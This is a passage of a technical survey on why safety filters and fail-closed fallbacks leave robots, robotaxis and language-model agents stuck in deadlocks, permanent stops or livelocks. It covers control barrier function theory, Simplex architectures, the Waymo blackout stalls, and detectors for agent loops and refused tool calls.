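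A small shift therefore grows as e^(2t). If the robot starts 1 cm to one side, it slides round to θ = 120° in about three seconds. There the request no longer points into the obstacle, and the robot drives straight to the goal. The equilibrium is a **saddle point**, which attracts the robot along one line and repels it on either side of that line, so only a robot that starts exactly above the obstacle gets stuck.

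### A wide flat wall

Now replace the obstacle with a wall 10 m wide, from x = −5 to x = 5, whose top is also at y = 3 and whose bottom is at y = 1. Along the top, h = y − 3 and ∇h = (0, 1), so a robot touching the wall may not move downwards. At (x, 3) the planner requests (−x, −3), and the filter passes on (−x, 0). Therefore

ẋ = −x,

and a sideways shift shrinks as e^(−t). A robot that reaches the wall 2 m from the middle comes within a centimetre of (0, 3) after about five seconds. This equilibrium is **asymptotically stable**, which means that paths starting near it stay near it and converge to it. Pushing the robot a metre to the side does not free it, because the planner's own request brings it back.

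For obstacles between these two cases, suppose the top curves like a circle of radius R. A small sideways shift then changes at the rate 3/R − 1, where 3 is the distance to the goal in metres. The rate is 2 for the round obstacle and −1 for the wall. The robot gets trapped if the obstacle is flatter at the top than a circle of radius 3 m around the goal.

Whether the robot gets trapped also depends on the planner's request. If the planner requests (−6x, −y), it corrects sideways errors six times as strongly as vertical ones. A sideways shift at the round obstacle then changes at the rate 3 − 6 = −3, so the shift shrinks and even this obstacle traps the robot.

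Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, found this effect in a related program. The program uses a control Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the goal, positive elsewhere, and can always be reduced by some input. It chooses a small input that satisfies the barrier condition and, if possible, reduces V at a required rate. It can miss this rate, which adds a penalty to its objective, but can never violate the barrier condition.

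For control-affine systems, the paper locates the equilibria other than the goal. When the robot's input is its velocity and V is convex, it also gives a sufficient condition for such an equilibrium to be asymptotically stable, which is that H_V − cH_h is positive definite. Here c is the number for which ∇V = c∇h at the equilibrium, and H_V and H_h are the matrices of second derivatives of V and h. With V = (x² + y²)/2, the sideways entry of H_V − cH_h is 1 − 3 = −2 for the round obstacle and 1 for the wall, the same rates as above with the signs reversed.

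The paper's simulation uses a round obstacle of radius 1.5 centred at (0, 3) and V = 3x² + y²/2. The sideways entry is 6 − 3 = 3, and the top of the obstacle traps even a robot that starts at (4, 4). Engineers therefore cannot assume noise will free the robot, even from a single convex obstacle.

### Changing the barrier function does not help

*Independence of Closed-Loop Equilibria and Stability* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2024) proves that an engineer cannot remove unwanted equilibria by choosing a different function h to describe the same safe set. For a given safe set, the number and location of these equilibria depend neither on h nor on α, and they all lie on the set's boundary. The result covers control-affine systems and a broad class of programs, including safety filters. It requires strict barrier functions, meaning that every safe state has an input that satisfies the barrier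 condition with room to spare, and any other constraints in the program must leave such room too.

For example, suppose the engineer multiplies h by x² + y² + 1, which is positive everywhere and so leaves the safe set unchanged. When the robot is at (0, 3), the gradient becomes ten times as long but keeps its direction. The condition becomes 20u_y ≥ 0, which permits the same velocities as before. Changing α has no effect at that point either, because h is zero on the boundary and α(0) = 0. It only changes how early the filter starts slowing the robot.

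Chen and colleagues also prove that, for safety filters, the choice of barrier function within an equivalence class does not affect whether an unwanted equilibrium is stable. Multiplying h by a smooth positive function, as here, keeps it in the same class.

The engineer can still change the safe set, for example by forbidding a disc that contains the whole wall. Robots slide around a disc, but a disc that covers this wall without covering the goal has to be more than 26 m across. The filter would then keep the robot out of a large area of safe floor, and to draw the disc, the engineer would have to know where the goal is.

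### Counting equilibria, and two other failures

Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, study control-affine systems in which the requested input, without a filter, would bring the system to its goal from every starting state. They reduce the search for unwanted equilibria to an equation. For a robot whose input is its velocity, a point on the boundary is an unwanted equilibrium exactly when

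k(s) = δ∇h(s) for some δ < 0,

which means that the request points straight into the obstacle. At the top of the round obstacle, δ is −1.5. At the bottom, the equation holds only with δ = 0.5, so the robot does not stop there.

In the plane, with one bounded obstacle, they prove that the number of unwanted equilibria is odd, with one more saddle point than stable equilibria, as long as every equilibrium is one of these two kinds. The round obstacle has one saddle point. The wall, with slightly rounded corners, has a stable equilibrium in the middle of its top and a saddle point at each upper corner. At these corners, paths that end at the stable equilibrium separate from paths that go round the wall. If the safe set is bounded and connected, the number of unwanted equilibria is even, with equally many of each kind.

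At least one saddle point is therefore unavoidable in this setting. The paper cites an earlier theorem that no safe controller can bring the system to its goal from every safe state when there is a bounded obstacle in the plane. At best, the states from which it fails form a thin line, as they do above the round obstacle.

Choi and colleagues found that the state can also grow without limit under a filter. Suppose a cart's only input is its acceleration, and a rule requires its velocity to be at least its position minus 1. The cart may rest at its goal, position 0. But at position 2 it has to move away from the goal at 1 m/s or more, at position 3 it has to move at 2 m/s or more, and the required speed keeps rising as it moves away, whatever the planner requests. According to Mestres and colleagues, every linear system with fewer inputs than state variables has some safe set with this problem.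 They rule out this growth when the boundary of the safe set is bounded and α is a straight line with a steep enough slope. How steep it must be depends on where the system starts. Choi and colleagues' conditions also cover unbounded boundaries.

A filter can also cause livelock. Mestres and colleagues rule out limit cycles, paths that repeat forever, for systems in the plane with finitely many obstacles when α is linear and steep enough. Every bounded path then ends at an equilibrium. In three dimensions, they construct a counterexample with a spherical obstacle of radius 1. The unfiltered system moves to the goal while turning around an axis through the sphere. With the filter, it can travel forever around a circle of radius 0.92 on the side of the sphere facing away from the goal, and no choice of h or α removes this path. A real machine would not stay on this circle for long, however,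 because a small shift off it grows and takes the system either to a stop on the sphere or around the sphere to the goal.

### Corners between obstacles

Chen and colleagues extend their results to several obstacles only if the obstacles do not touch. Reis, Carvalho and Aguiar (2025) allow obstacles to overlap in *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions*. Their analysis covers control-affine systems with either kind of program, as long as some input satisfies all the barrier conditions.

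They prove that when several barrier conditions are active at an equilibrium, meaning that each holds with nothing to spare, the equilibrium lies where the corresponding boundaries meet. For a safety filter and a robot whose input is its velocity, it must also satisfy

k(s) + λ₁∇h₁(s) + λ₂∇h₂(s) + … = 0, with every λ at least zero.

Suppose two walls form a V whose lowest point is at (0, 3), and the robot comes down between them. The gradients of the two barrier functions are (1, 1) and (−1, 1), and the request at the bottom is (0, −3). Neither gradient points directly opposite the request, so neither wall alone would stop the robot. With only the first wall, the filter would output (1.5, −1.5), and the robot would slide down to the right at 2.1 m/s. With only the second, it would slide down to the left at the same speed. With both walls, the equation holds with λ₁ = λ₂ = 1.5, and the robot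 stops. This stop is stable because a robot pushed up either wall slides back to the corner.

An engineer who checks each obstacle separately would therefore miss this trap. The paper derives a stability condition for these equilibria too, which identifies cases where engineers can destabilise or remove them.

### Robots that block one another

Other robots can also act as obstacles, even if every robot has a correct filter. Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022), in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, analyse a method for robot teams by Wang, Ames and Egerstedt. Each robot chooses its velocity and requests motion towards its own goal. For robots i and j at positions pᵢ and pⱼ, the barrier function is

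h_ij = |pᵢ − pⱼ|² − D²,

where D is the distance they must keep. Each robot takes responsibility for half of the barrier condition, so it can run its filter without knowing what the other robot will do.

Suppose two robots face each other 4 m apart, each with a goal 6 m straight ahead, beyond the other robot. With D = 1 and equal requests, they slow down and stop 1 m apart, each 4.5 m from its goal. Grover and colleagues prove that this deadlock occurs whenever both robots and both goals lie on one line and each robot has to pass the other. Making one robot's requests stronger changes which filter intervenes first but does not prevent the deadlock, because neither the requests nor the filters produce sideways motion.

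If the two robots are slightly out of line, they slide round each other, because their relative position moves like a robot going round a disc. Three robots can block one another more firmly. Grover and colleagues prove that three robots with equal controllers deadlock if they start at the corners of an equilateral triangle and have to cross to the opposite side. They stop in a smaller triangle with sides of length D.

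In this triangle, each robot's two neighbours lie 30° on either side of the direction to the centre, and the robot's filter forbids moving towards either neighbour. Any request that points between the neighbours therefore results in zero velocity. If the triangle is turned by a few degrees, every request still points between the neighbours, so the robots stay where they are. The neighbours block the robot in the same way as the two walls of a corner. In one of the paper's experiments, three small wheeled robots with these filters stopped, and a person had to free them.

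The paper shows that in a deadlock among any number of robots, the pull of each robot's request cancels the push from the neighbours exactly D away. Every deadlocked robot has at least one such neighbour, and the number of possible arrangements grows combinatorially with the number of robots.

### Ways to free the robot

A filter can detect many of these stops without being given the goal's location. Grover and colleagues define deadlock as the filter outputting zero while the requested command is nonzero, and the filter has access to both values. In practice, the robot's speed only approaches zero, so engineers need a speed threshold and a waiting time. The test also cannot distinguish a trapped robot from one that is correctly waiting for a person to pass.

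One remedy is to change the requested input. On the round obstacle, replacing (−6x, −y) with (−x, −y) turns the trap into a saddle point. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada automate a similar change by rotating V around the goal whenever its gradient nearly aligns with the barrier function's. For a convex barrier function and an input that can move the state in any direction, they prove that no equilibria remain on the boundary where the robot could stop, but not that every path reaches the goal. For certain classes of systems with quadratic functions, Reis and Aguiar (2024), in *On the Stability of Undesirable Equilibria in the Quadratic Program Framework*, instead reshape V until only the goal is a stable equilibrium.

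Both methods need to know the goal, because V has its minimum there. They also replace the request with one the engineer designed, so they no longer act as filters for an arbitrary planner. Even choosing the request freely may not be enough. Mestres and colleagues give an example with a non-convex obstacle where a stable unwanted equilibrium remains for every request that would reach the goal without the filter.

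A second remedy is to add a sideways motion, which the controller can do without knowing the goal. For the round obstacle, a centimetre is enough, and two robots that meet head-on can each turn to their own right. On the flat wall, though, adding a constant 1 m/s to the right changes the motion to ẋ = 1 − x, so the robot moves 1 m along the wall and stops again. To reach the end of the wall, 5 m away, it would need an added velocity of more than 5 m/s. The controller could instead ignore the request and follow the wall, but then it has to decide when to stop following it, and the obvious test is whether the way to the goal is clear.

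Where engineers add the sideways motion also affects safety. If they add it to the request before the filter, the safety proof still holds, because it covers every request. Reis and Aguiar warn that a method that perturbs the safety constraints instead can let the system leave the safe set if the deadlock is on the boundary. With a safety filter, every unwanted equilibrium is on the boundary, so the warning applies to all of them.

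Grover and colleagues reject random perturbations because they don't guarantee that the robots won't deadlock again. Instead, they use the geometry of the deadlock to design controllers that provably lead the robots out of it, and they test these controllers on two and three robots. They also report a finding by Duhaut and colleagues that robots must share information about the overall situation to avoid deadlock.

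The third remedy is to get a new waypoint from the planner, such as (7, 0) for the wall. From (0, 3) the requested velocity becomes (7, −3), the filter removes the downward part, and the robot slides right until it passes the end of the wall. It then drives to the waypoint, and the planner can send it to the goal along the clear floor below the wall. The planner needs the goal and a map that shows where the wall ends, while the controller needs only the current waypoint. Controllers that filter the waypoint instead of the velocity also need a new one from the planner when they freeze a waypoint that they cannot safely approach.

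This remedy doesn't change the safety proof and can handle walls of any width, but it works only if the planner responds to the stop. If the planner sends (0, 0) again, the robot stays at (0, 3).

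## Fallbacks that stop the system and do not restart it

A safety filter checks each request separately, so a better waypoint can get a stopped robot moving again at the next decision. Other controllers take over from the planner completely when it becomes dangerous, and something then has to return control to the planner.

The standard example is the Simplex architecture, which Sha presented in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) describes its three parts. An advanced controller, designed for performance, runs the machine in normal operation. It may contain bugs or an unverified neural network. A certified baseline controller can keep the machine inside a safe region. A certified decision module monitors the state and gives control to the baseline controller if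 the machine could otherwise leave the safe region before the next decision. The advanced controller acts as the planner, and the other two parts together form the certified controller. The machine's **fallback** is what it does under the baseline controller.

### Two switching conditions

The decision module needs one condition for switching to the fallback and another for switching back. Safety depends on the switch to the fallback. If the module misses a single moment at which the advanced controller could take the machine out of the safe region, the proof of safety by induction over time fails.

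Safety also requires that the module return control to the advanced controller only if the machine cannot leave the region during another period under that controller. The module can meet this condition by never returning control. For the task to progress, the fallback has to bring the machine to a state in which the module may return control, and the module then has to do so.

If an engineer deletes the rule for switching back from the baseline controller, that controller stays in charge. It is certified to keep the machine safe for as long as it runs, so the safety proof still holds and every safety test still passes. Engineers therefore have to check for this mistake separately.

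### A rover that goes back to recharge

Phan and colleagues give an example of a fallback that the system can exit. Their simulated rover has to visit a list of targets and may need to recharge on the way. It has no map but remembers the last power station it passed. They prove that it never runs out of power and never hits a stationary obstacle.

They apply Simplex to the planner itself. The advanced planner chooses the next target, and the baseline planner always chooses the last power station. The decision module switches to the baseline planner when

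B ≤ E_step + E_turn + E_back + (1 + ε)F.

B is the battery level, E_step is the most energy the rover can use before the next decision, and E_turn is the energy it needs to turn around. E_back is the most energy it can need to return from its next position to its current one. F is the energy it has used since the last station, and ε allows for errors in retracing the path. The right-hand side covers the worst case, in which the advanced planner sends the rover farther away for one more period and the rover must then retrace its whole path.

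The layer that steers the rover must stay within this energy budget. Its baseline controller guarantees this by following the recorded path backwards, but its ordinary controller doesn't. A signal from the planner's decision module therefore makes the steering layer switch to its baseline controller at the same time as the planner switches. Phan and colleagues call this coordinated switching. Without it, the planner could order a return that the steering layer isn't guaranteed to complete.

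Under the proof, the advanced planner may take over again only when the same inequality is false. In the simulation, the battery holds 100 units, ε is zero and the first three terms on the right add up to 5.6. On the way back, B and F fall at the same rate, so the inequality stays true. At the station, F is zero, so any charge above 5.6 units makes the inequality false. In one run, the rover turned back with 29.07 units and reached the station with 0.07. It then recharged fully and took a different path to its last target.

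This fallback brings the rover to the place where the exit condition can become true, but the energy proof doesn't require the rover to leave. The proof covers the case in which the baseline planner stays in charge from one decision to the next, so a rover that stays at a station under that planner forever is safe.

Even if the rover leaves the station, it may not reach its target. With a full battery, it turns back after using about 47 units. If the target is 60 units away and there is no station on the way, the rover will keep setting out, turning back and recharging without reaching it.

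### Visiting every target in time

Phan and colleagues write that Simplex is not intended to guarantee liveness properties in general, because the decision module looks only one period ahead. They consider mission completion instead, which requires the rover to visit all its targets within a set time.

The solution resembles the deadline filter on the hospital map. The decision module calculates how long the baseline controllers could need to visit all the remaining targets. The advanced planner may stay in charge only if, from every position the rover could reach in the next period, this time would be shorter than the time then left. (The paper prints this inequality as the condition for switching, but it describes the states in which no switch is necessary.)

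This guarantee needs assumptions that the two safety proofs do not:

- The rover has a map that shows the targets and the location and shape of every obstacle.
- Its battery lasts for the whole mission.
- The baseline steering controller has a known upper limit on the time it takes to drive between any two points.

Phan and colleagues suggest obtaining such a limit by finding a collision-free path with a standard search algorithm and restricting the rover to turning on the spot or driving straight at a constant speed. The deadline must also be achievable at the start, because the induction needs a base case.

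Under these assumptions, the fallback can be permanent. The baseline planner outputs one target after another, so the rover finishes its mission, though slowly, even if the advanced planner never regains control.

The results do not give one rover all three guarantees, because the guarantee of mission completion assumes that the rover never needs to recharge. A rover that has to drive back to a station could miss its deadline. Phan and colleagues outline a proof of mission completion, but they simulate only the version with energy safety and collision avoidance.

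### Four ways to stop for good

Many fallbacks only stop the machine. When Phan and colleagues' rover comes too close to an obstacle, for example, its baseline controller stops it. Such a design is **fail-closed**, meaning that doubt or failure leads to refusal or stopping. The stop can become permanent in at least four ways.

The fallback may have no exit. Suppose sunlight blinds the hospital robot's laser scanner for a second. The scanner fails a self-test, the software sets a fault flag and the robot stops. The scanner then recovers, but no code clears the flag, so the robot stays stopped. Engineers may leave out an automatic exit deliberately, because readings from a scanner that has just failed are weak evidence that it has recovered. They then need to arrange for a person to inspect the robot and restart it.

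Leaving the fallback may also require an action that the fallback forbids. Suppose the robot has stopped half a metre from a wall, and the decision module returns control only when the nearest object is at least a metre away. The robot would have to reverse, but the fallback holds the brakes on, so the robot stays stopped. Letting it reverse slowly along the path it had just taken would solve this, as long as nobody had stepped into that path.

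Two robots can get stuck if each yields to the other. Suppose each of two delivery robots stops when another robot comes within two metres, and continues once the other has moved away. If they meet at a doorway, both stop and neither moves away. Robots whose safety filters stop them head-on can slide past each other if they are slightly out of line, but these two stay stopped because their rule depends only on distance. Engineers can break the symmetry by letting the robot with the lower serial number drive slowly past while the other waits.

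Finally, the exit may depend on a person or service that is overloaded. Suppose one technician looks after 40 robots and needs three minutes to check and release each. A single stopped robot is soon moving again, but if a fire alarm closes every door in the hospital, all 40 may stop at once, and the technician needs two hours to release them. If robots keep stopping faster than the technician can release them, some may never move again.

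### A safe stop is not an arrival

*Planning to Stop* (Zheng, Zhang and Liu, 2026) gives a guarantee that distinguishes stopping safely from arriving at the goal. Its planner, GeoDiff, searches for motions that bring a robot to rest inside a small goal region, for example after it has passed through a narrow doorway. A verifier accepts a motion only if it can show that, for every starting state and disturbance within stated bounds, the robot stays clear of obstacles, can brake safely, and has its planned final stop inside the goal.

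The robot may also have to brake before it reaches its destination. This contingency stop only has to be safe, and the paper counts it as an abort, not an arrival. The guarantee of arrival therefore assumes that the robot does not abort early. It also assumes that each part of the motion finishes within a known time, and that the whole motion, including the stop, ends before the robot's information about its surroundings expires. Even refusing to issue a new command is safe only when the robot has a valid way to stop from its current state.

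A fail-closed robot would also stay at its starting point if the planner could not find a motion that the verifier accepted. In the paper's tests on floor plans, where the robot had to stop within 5 cm of the goal position, GeoDiff found a certified motion within 15 seconds for 61 of 139 tasks, and a baseline version found one for 44. The best outside planner found routes for 119 tasks, but only 13 of these led to a certified motion. These are counts of proofs, not physical arrivals, and a rejected motion does not show that the task is impossible. But they suggest that a robot that moves only with a proof would leave many feasible tasks undone.

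### The San Francisco power failure

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Fortune (2025) reported that many of Waymo's driverless taxis blocked the streets. Some stopped abruptly in front of dark signals with their hazard lights blinking. Others stopped in the middle of intersections, forcing cars to swerve around them.

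Waymo's first account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), attributes the stops to a backlog of requests for human confirmation. Its cars treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, but sometimes a car requests confirmation from a remote operator before it crosses. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution early in its service. They had worked during smaller outages, but this time many cars requested confirmation at the same time.

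Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that some traffic signals had failed by noon, but that its cars had no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests from the cars rose well above normal, and some cars waited at intersections for a reply. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it in most areas the next day.

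At some point between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area. They logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the commission's definition, a car could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the other cars. Some later reports mistook stops for cars and described more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. The count also includes stops caused by congestion and other drivers, so not every stop happened at a dark signal.

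These figures come from the operator, but the city's experience is consistent with an overloaded service. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one dispatcher was on hold for 53 minutes. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), which covers a city hearing in March, puts the number of remote operators at 70 for a nationwide fleet of about 3,000 cars.

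Waymo's cars had a fail-closed fallback that a human had to release, although Waymo's accounts do not describe a Simplex architecture. The power failure caused hundreds of cars to stop for the same reason, and they all depended on the same group of people to continue. Testing one car at a time would not have revealed this problem, because each car would have received a prompt answer. Most of the stops were temporary, so those cars satisfied a requirement to "eventually move again", but that requirement is too weak for a car in the middle of an intersection.

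Waymo has since changed how its cars leave this fallback. Its filing describes an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals and a way to mark a region as blacked out. In a region-wide outage, cars at dark signals no longer need to contact remote assistance, a company director said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This should prevent the same backlog, but it also removes a safety check Waymo had introduced, so the cars now have to judge dark intersections reliably by themselves. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that they can, although a remote operator may have confirmed some of them.

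### What stopped cars do to others

A car that stops at an intersection may avoid a collision but put other people in danger. At least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services during the power failure, according to *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's summary of the March hearing. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power failure. In January, a Waymo representative had told the state commission that stalled cars obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

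First responders also had to move two of the cars. City officials told the hearing that this makes responders "default roadside assistance" and takes them away from emergencies. Responders can call Waymo and ask a remote operator to move a car, but the fire department said operators sometimes cannot do it.

One stopped car can also stop the cars behind it. In KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the president of the local firefighters' union described lines of driverless cars in which the first cannot determine what to do and the rest become "paperweights". Each car behind it may be right not to drive into the one in front, but none can leave until the first moves.

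Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued that the outage showed the need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). A 2024 California law already addressed part of the problem. By July 2026, companies must run a phone line on which first responders can reach a human operator within 30 seconds. The 30-second limit applies only to answering the call, so an ambulance blocked by a stopped car still has to wait until someone moves the car.

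The blackout remedy also covers only one reason for stopping. On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars struggled with the growing traffic and crowds before a fireworks show, according to a letter from the mayor that KQED reported. By the end of the show, cars were stuck in traffic lanes and had brought traffic to a standstill, trapping public shuttle buses. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reported that some cars had run out of charge. A remote operator's confirmation cannot release a car with an empty battery.

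In November 2026, several Waymo cars stalled in heavy rain, and the company halted its San Francisco service for a day. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reported that the company suspended service throughout the Bay Area before the next storms arrived. The suspension is also a fail-closed decision, but it stops the cars before they can block a road. The service then carries no passengers until the company decides the weather has improved enough to resume.

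## Planners and controllers that keep acting without progress

A fallback that always returns control to the planner doesn't guarantee a delivery either, because the planner can send the robot straight back to the place where the controller took over. If this keeps happening, the robot is in a livelock, as it was when the planner alternated between the start and the bay. The planner's requests in that example were pointless, but a livelock can also arise when every request is reasonable.

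Suppose three routes lead from the lobby to the dock. The shortest goes through door A, the next through door B, and the longest through the basement. The controller's specification is to stop the robot at any doorway with too little clearance and report "route refused". The planner keeps a list of refused routes with room for one entry, and its specification is to send the shortest route from the robot's current position that is not on the list. Linen trolleys stand in doors A and B, and the basement is clear.

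| Step | Robot at | On the list | Planner requests | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lobby | nothing | A | The robot drives to door A, and the controller refuses |
| 2 | door A | A | B | The robot drives to door B, and the controller refuses |
| 3 | door B | B | A | The robot drives to door A, and the controller refuses |
| 4 | door A | A | B | The robot drives to door B, and the controller refuses |

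By step 3, the planner no longer has a record of the first refusal, and from door B the route through door A is shorter than the one through the basement. Step 4 begins in the same state as step 2. If the trolleys stay where they are, the robot will drive between the two doors forever and never try the basement.

Both layers meet their specifications at every step. An engineer can prove from the repeated state that the robot will never arrive, but only if they know that the state includes the planner's list and that nothing else will change.

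### Refusals without a reason

This planner can identify which door stopped the robot. Suppose instead that the controller checks a whole route before the robot sets off and returns only yes or no. Ten walls separate the lobby from the dock, and each has two doors, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 routes. If both doors in one wall are shut, even a planner that records every refusal must try all 1,024 routes to establish that none is open.

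If the controller reports which door is shut, two refusals are enough. Whichever doors are shut, the planner never needs more than 11 refusals, because each one rules out one door, and after 11 at least one wall has had both its doors ruled out.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) measured how explaining refusals affects language-model agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task by calling software tools. A controller checks each call against a policy written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The study tested five Qwen models on simulated customer service for shops, airlines and phone companies. In one set of runs, the controller told the agent only that a refused call had not gone through. In another, it also gave the violated rule and a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm an exchange.

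When refusals came with reasons, the number of refused calls fell from 983 to 719. The agents recovered from 48 denied actions (9.1%), up from 34 (5.5%). One of the smaller models needed 1.4 attempts per denied action instead of 1.9. Four of the five models completed more tasks with reasons, but the largest completed fewer. Each task ran only once under each condition, with some randomness in both the agent and the simulated customer, so small differences may be due to chance.

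Even when given reasons for the denials, the agents recovered from fewer than one denied action in ten. This low rate is partly appropriate, because the policy forbids some actions in any form, such as cancelling a non-refundable ticket. In those cases, the agent should stop asking and tell the customer.

When a controller refuses a request, it can also suggest one that it would accept. If an account has spent 60 units of its 100-unit budget and the agent requests another 70, Sankar and colleagues' software can propose 40, with a proof that the policy permits it. It found such a repair for 88 of 252 recorded refusals caused by a wrong value in the call, typically within 2 milliseconds. The live controller doesn't yet search for repairs. The search also requires information about the task, because someone must specify which changes preserve the user's intent. A request for 40 units, for example,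 is useless to a customer who needs something that costs 70.

### Memory shorter than the cycle

A list with two entries would have sent the robot through the basement, but a list of any fixed length can fail the same way. Suppose a planner stores its last m refusals and always picks the first route, in a fixed order, that is not on the list. If the first m + 1 routes are blocked, the planner cycles through them forever, because the refusal of the last one pushes the first off the list.

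A search program can keep a list of refusals of any practical length, but a language model planner can lose its record of a refusal. Its memory is mostly the text of the conversation so far, and the software around the model may remove older parts when the text gets too long. *RADAgent* (2026), which describes a system that uses open language models to run DNA-analysis software, reports 24 such removals in 267 recorded runs but doesn't link them to loops. Engineers can prevent the loss of refusals by storing them separately and adding them to every prompt.

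A model may ignore failed attempts recorded in its own history. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) tests agents whose history shows that they have already made the same invalid move three times. In one example, an agent clicks the dead link again, while in another, the agent notes that nothing has happened and clicks a different link.

### Rapid switching at the edge of the safe set

A planner and a fallback can also undo each other's work. Suppose the fallback takes over whenever the nearest wall is less than 1 m away, reverses at 0.2 m/s, and returns control at 1 m. The planner's waypoint is behind the wall, so the planner drives forward at 0.2 m/s. If control can switch every half second, the planner drives the robot from 1 m to 0.9 m, the fallback reverses it to 1 m, and the cycle repeats, with control switching 7,200 times an hour.

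The usual remedy is **hysteresis**, which uses different thresholds for switching to the fallback and switching back. If the fallback returns control only at 1.5 m, control switches every three seconds, or 1,200 times an hour. This ends the rapid switching, but the robot still moves back and forth, now over 60 cm instead of 10 cm.

Hysteresis also delays the planner's return. If the planner finds a better waypoint just after the fallback takes over, it must wait three seconds to use that waypoint. In a corridor less than 3 m wide, the planner would never regain control, because no position there is at least 1.5 m from both walls. The wider gap between the thresholds would then have replaced a livelock with a permanent fallback.

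### Giving up a route or trying it again

The planner can end the cycle between the doors by permanently excluding each refused route. With n routes, it gets at most n refusals before it succeeds or declares failure. The number of untried routes acts as a rank that falls with each refusal. In the example, the robot would take the basement route after two refusals.

The drawback is that the planner also loses routes that were blocked only temporarily. Even if a nurse moves the trolley from door A a minute later, the robot takes the basement route on every later delivery. Over the months, something will probably block each route at some point, and a planner that never clears its list will then report failure even if every door is open.

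Engineers can instead let the planner try refused routes again, but this guarantees arrival only under a fairness assumption like the one about the porter. Schmuck and colleagues express such assumptions with **live edges**. If u is a position where the environment chooses what happens next, and e is one of its possible moves, the assumption is

□◇u ⇒ □◇e,

where □◇ means "infinitely often". Here u is the robot waiting at door A with a request to pass, and e is the robot getting through. If the robot asks infinitely often, it gets through infinitely often.

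This assumption is about the robot's attempts, not clock time. Door A might be clear for half of every hour while the robot always arrives in the other half. The door would then be open infinitely often, but the robot would never get through. Random waits between attempts make this pattern very unlikely.

Under this assumption, even the planner with one entry on its list will eventually deliver the parcel, because it keeps trying doors A and B. But it fails if both trolleys stay permanently. A better planner excludes each refused route until it has tried all three, then clears the list and starts again. It will eventually deliver the parcel if at least one route satisfies the assumption. Each round involves at most three refusals, but there is no limit on the number of rounds.

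Schmuck and colleagues show that live edges make it only slightly harder to compute a strategy for reaching a goal, which still takes polynomial time. A weaker assumption, that at least one of several doors will eventually open if the robot keeps asking, can make the problem NP-complete, and no efficient general method is known for NP-complete problems.

In practice, the planner has to give up at some point. Suppose each attempt at a door succeeds with probability 0.2, independently of the others. The robot needs five attempts on average, but ten in a row will fail about 11% of the time. A robot that gives up after ten attempts will therefore abandon a usable door about one time in nine, and it can't distinguish that door from one that never opens, because both produce ten failures.

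Retries also take time, and engineers can reduce their number by making the robot wait longer after each failure. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found this method, called exponential backoff, in one of them. If the waits double from one minute, the robot tries the door after 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 minutes. If someone moves the trolley after 16 minutes, the robot finds out 15 minutes later.

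### Detecting a cycle

With a limit on time or steps, an agent stuck in a cycle eventually stops and reports failure. Many agent frameworks offer these limits, but programmers sometimes omit them or apply them to the wrong part of the program. For *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026), Hou, Wang and colleagues built a tool that searches agent code for loops that can repeat costly actions without an effective limit. The tool reported 74 such loops in 6,549 projects, and the team confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects.

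One of these programs keeps calling the language model as long as the model's last answer requests a web search. The loop ends only if the model, acting as the planner, stops requesting searches. The tool examines only code and cannot detect an agent that stays within its limits without achieving anything.

Other detectors look for repetition while the agent runs. One of the coding agents in *Harness Engineering* asks the user what to do after three identical tool calls in a row. This test would miss the robot at the two doors, because its planner never makes the same request twice in a row. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests reporting a loop if the same call occurs twice within W steps, which would catch the robot but miss cycles longer than W. The guide also suggests an alarm if the agent's state has not changed for k steps, but this would miss the robot because it is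 always moving.

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a detector that compares the last 20 calls. Its developers added it after agents kept trying to read a file that didn't exist. A longer window catches longer cycles but also flags more harmless repetition. For example, a robot that checks every few seconds whether a patient's bed has passed repeats the same call for a good reason.

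Engineers could measure the delivery robot's progress by having its software record the shortest remaining distance to the dock so far and raise an alarm if this record has not improved for five minutes. Driving between the doors can't keep improving the record, so the alarm works for cycles of any length. But it also goes off if the robot waits six minutes for a bed, or if the basement route first leads away from the dock for that long.

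None of these detectors provides a route to the dock. When *RADAgent*'s software detects a repeated call, it prompts the model to stop and summarise its work. It did this 14 times and ended the loop in 12 cases. In the other two, the model continued until it reached the call limit. The paper attributes the loops to the model failing to detect that it had finished, so stopping was the right response. At door B, stopping would leave the parcel undelivered. The coding agents that ask a user avoid this problem, but only when the user has time to answer.

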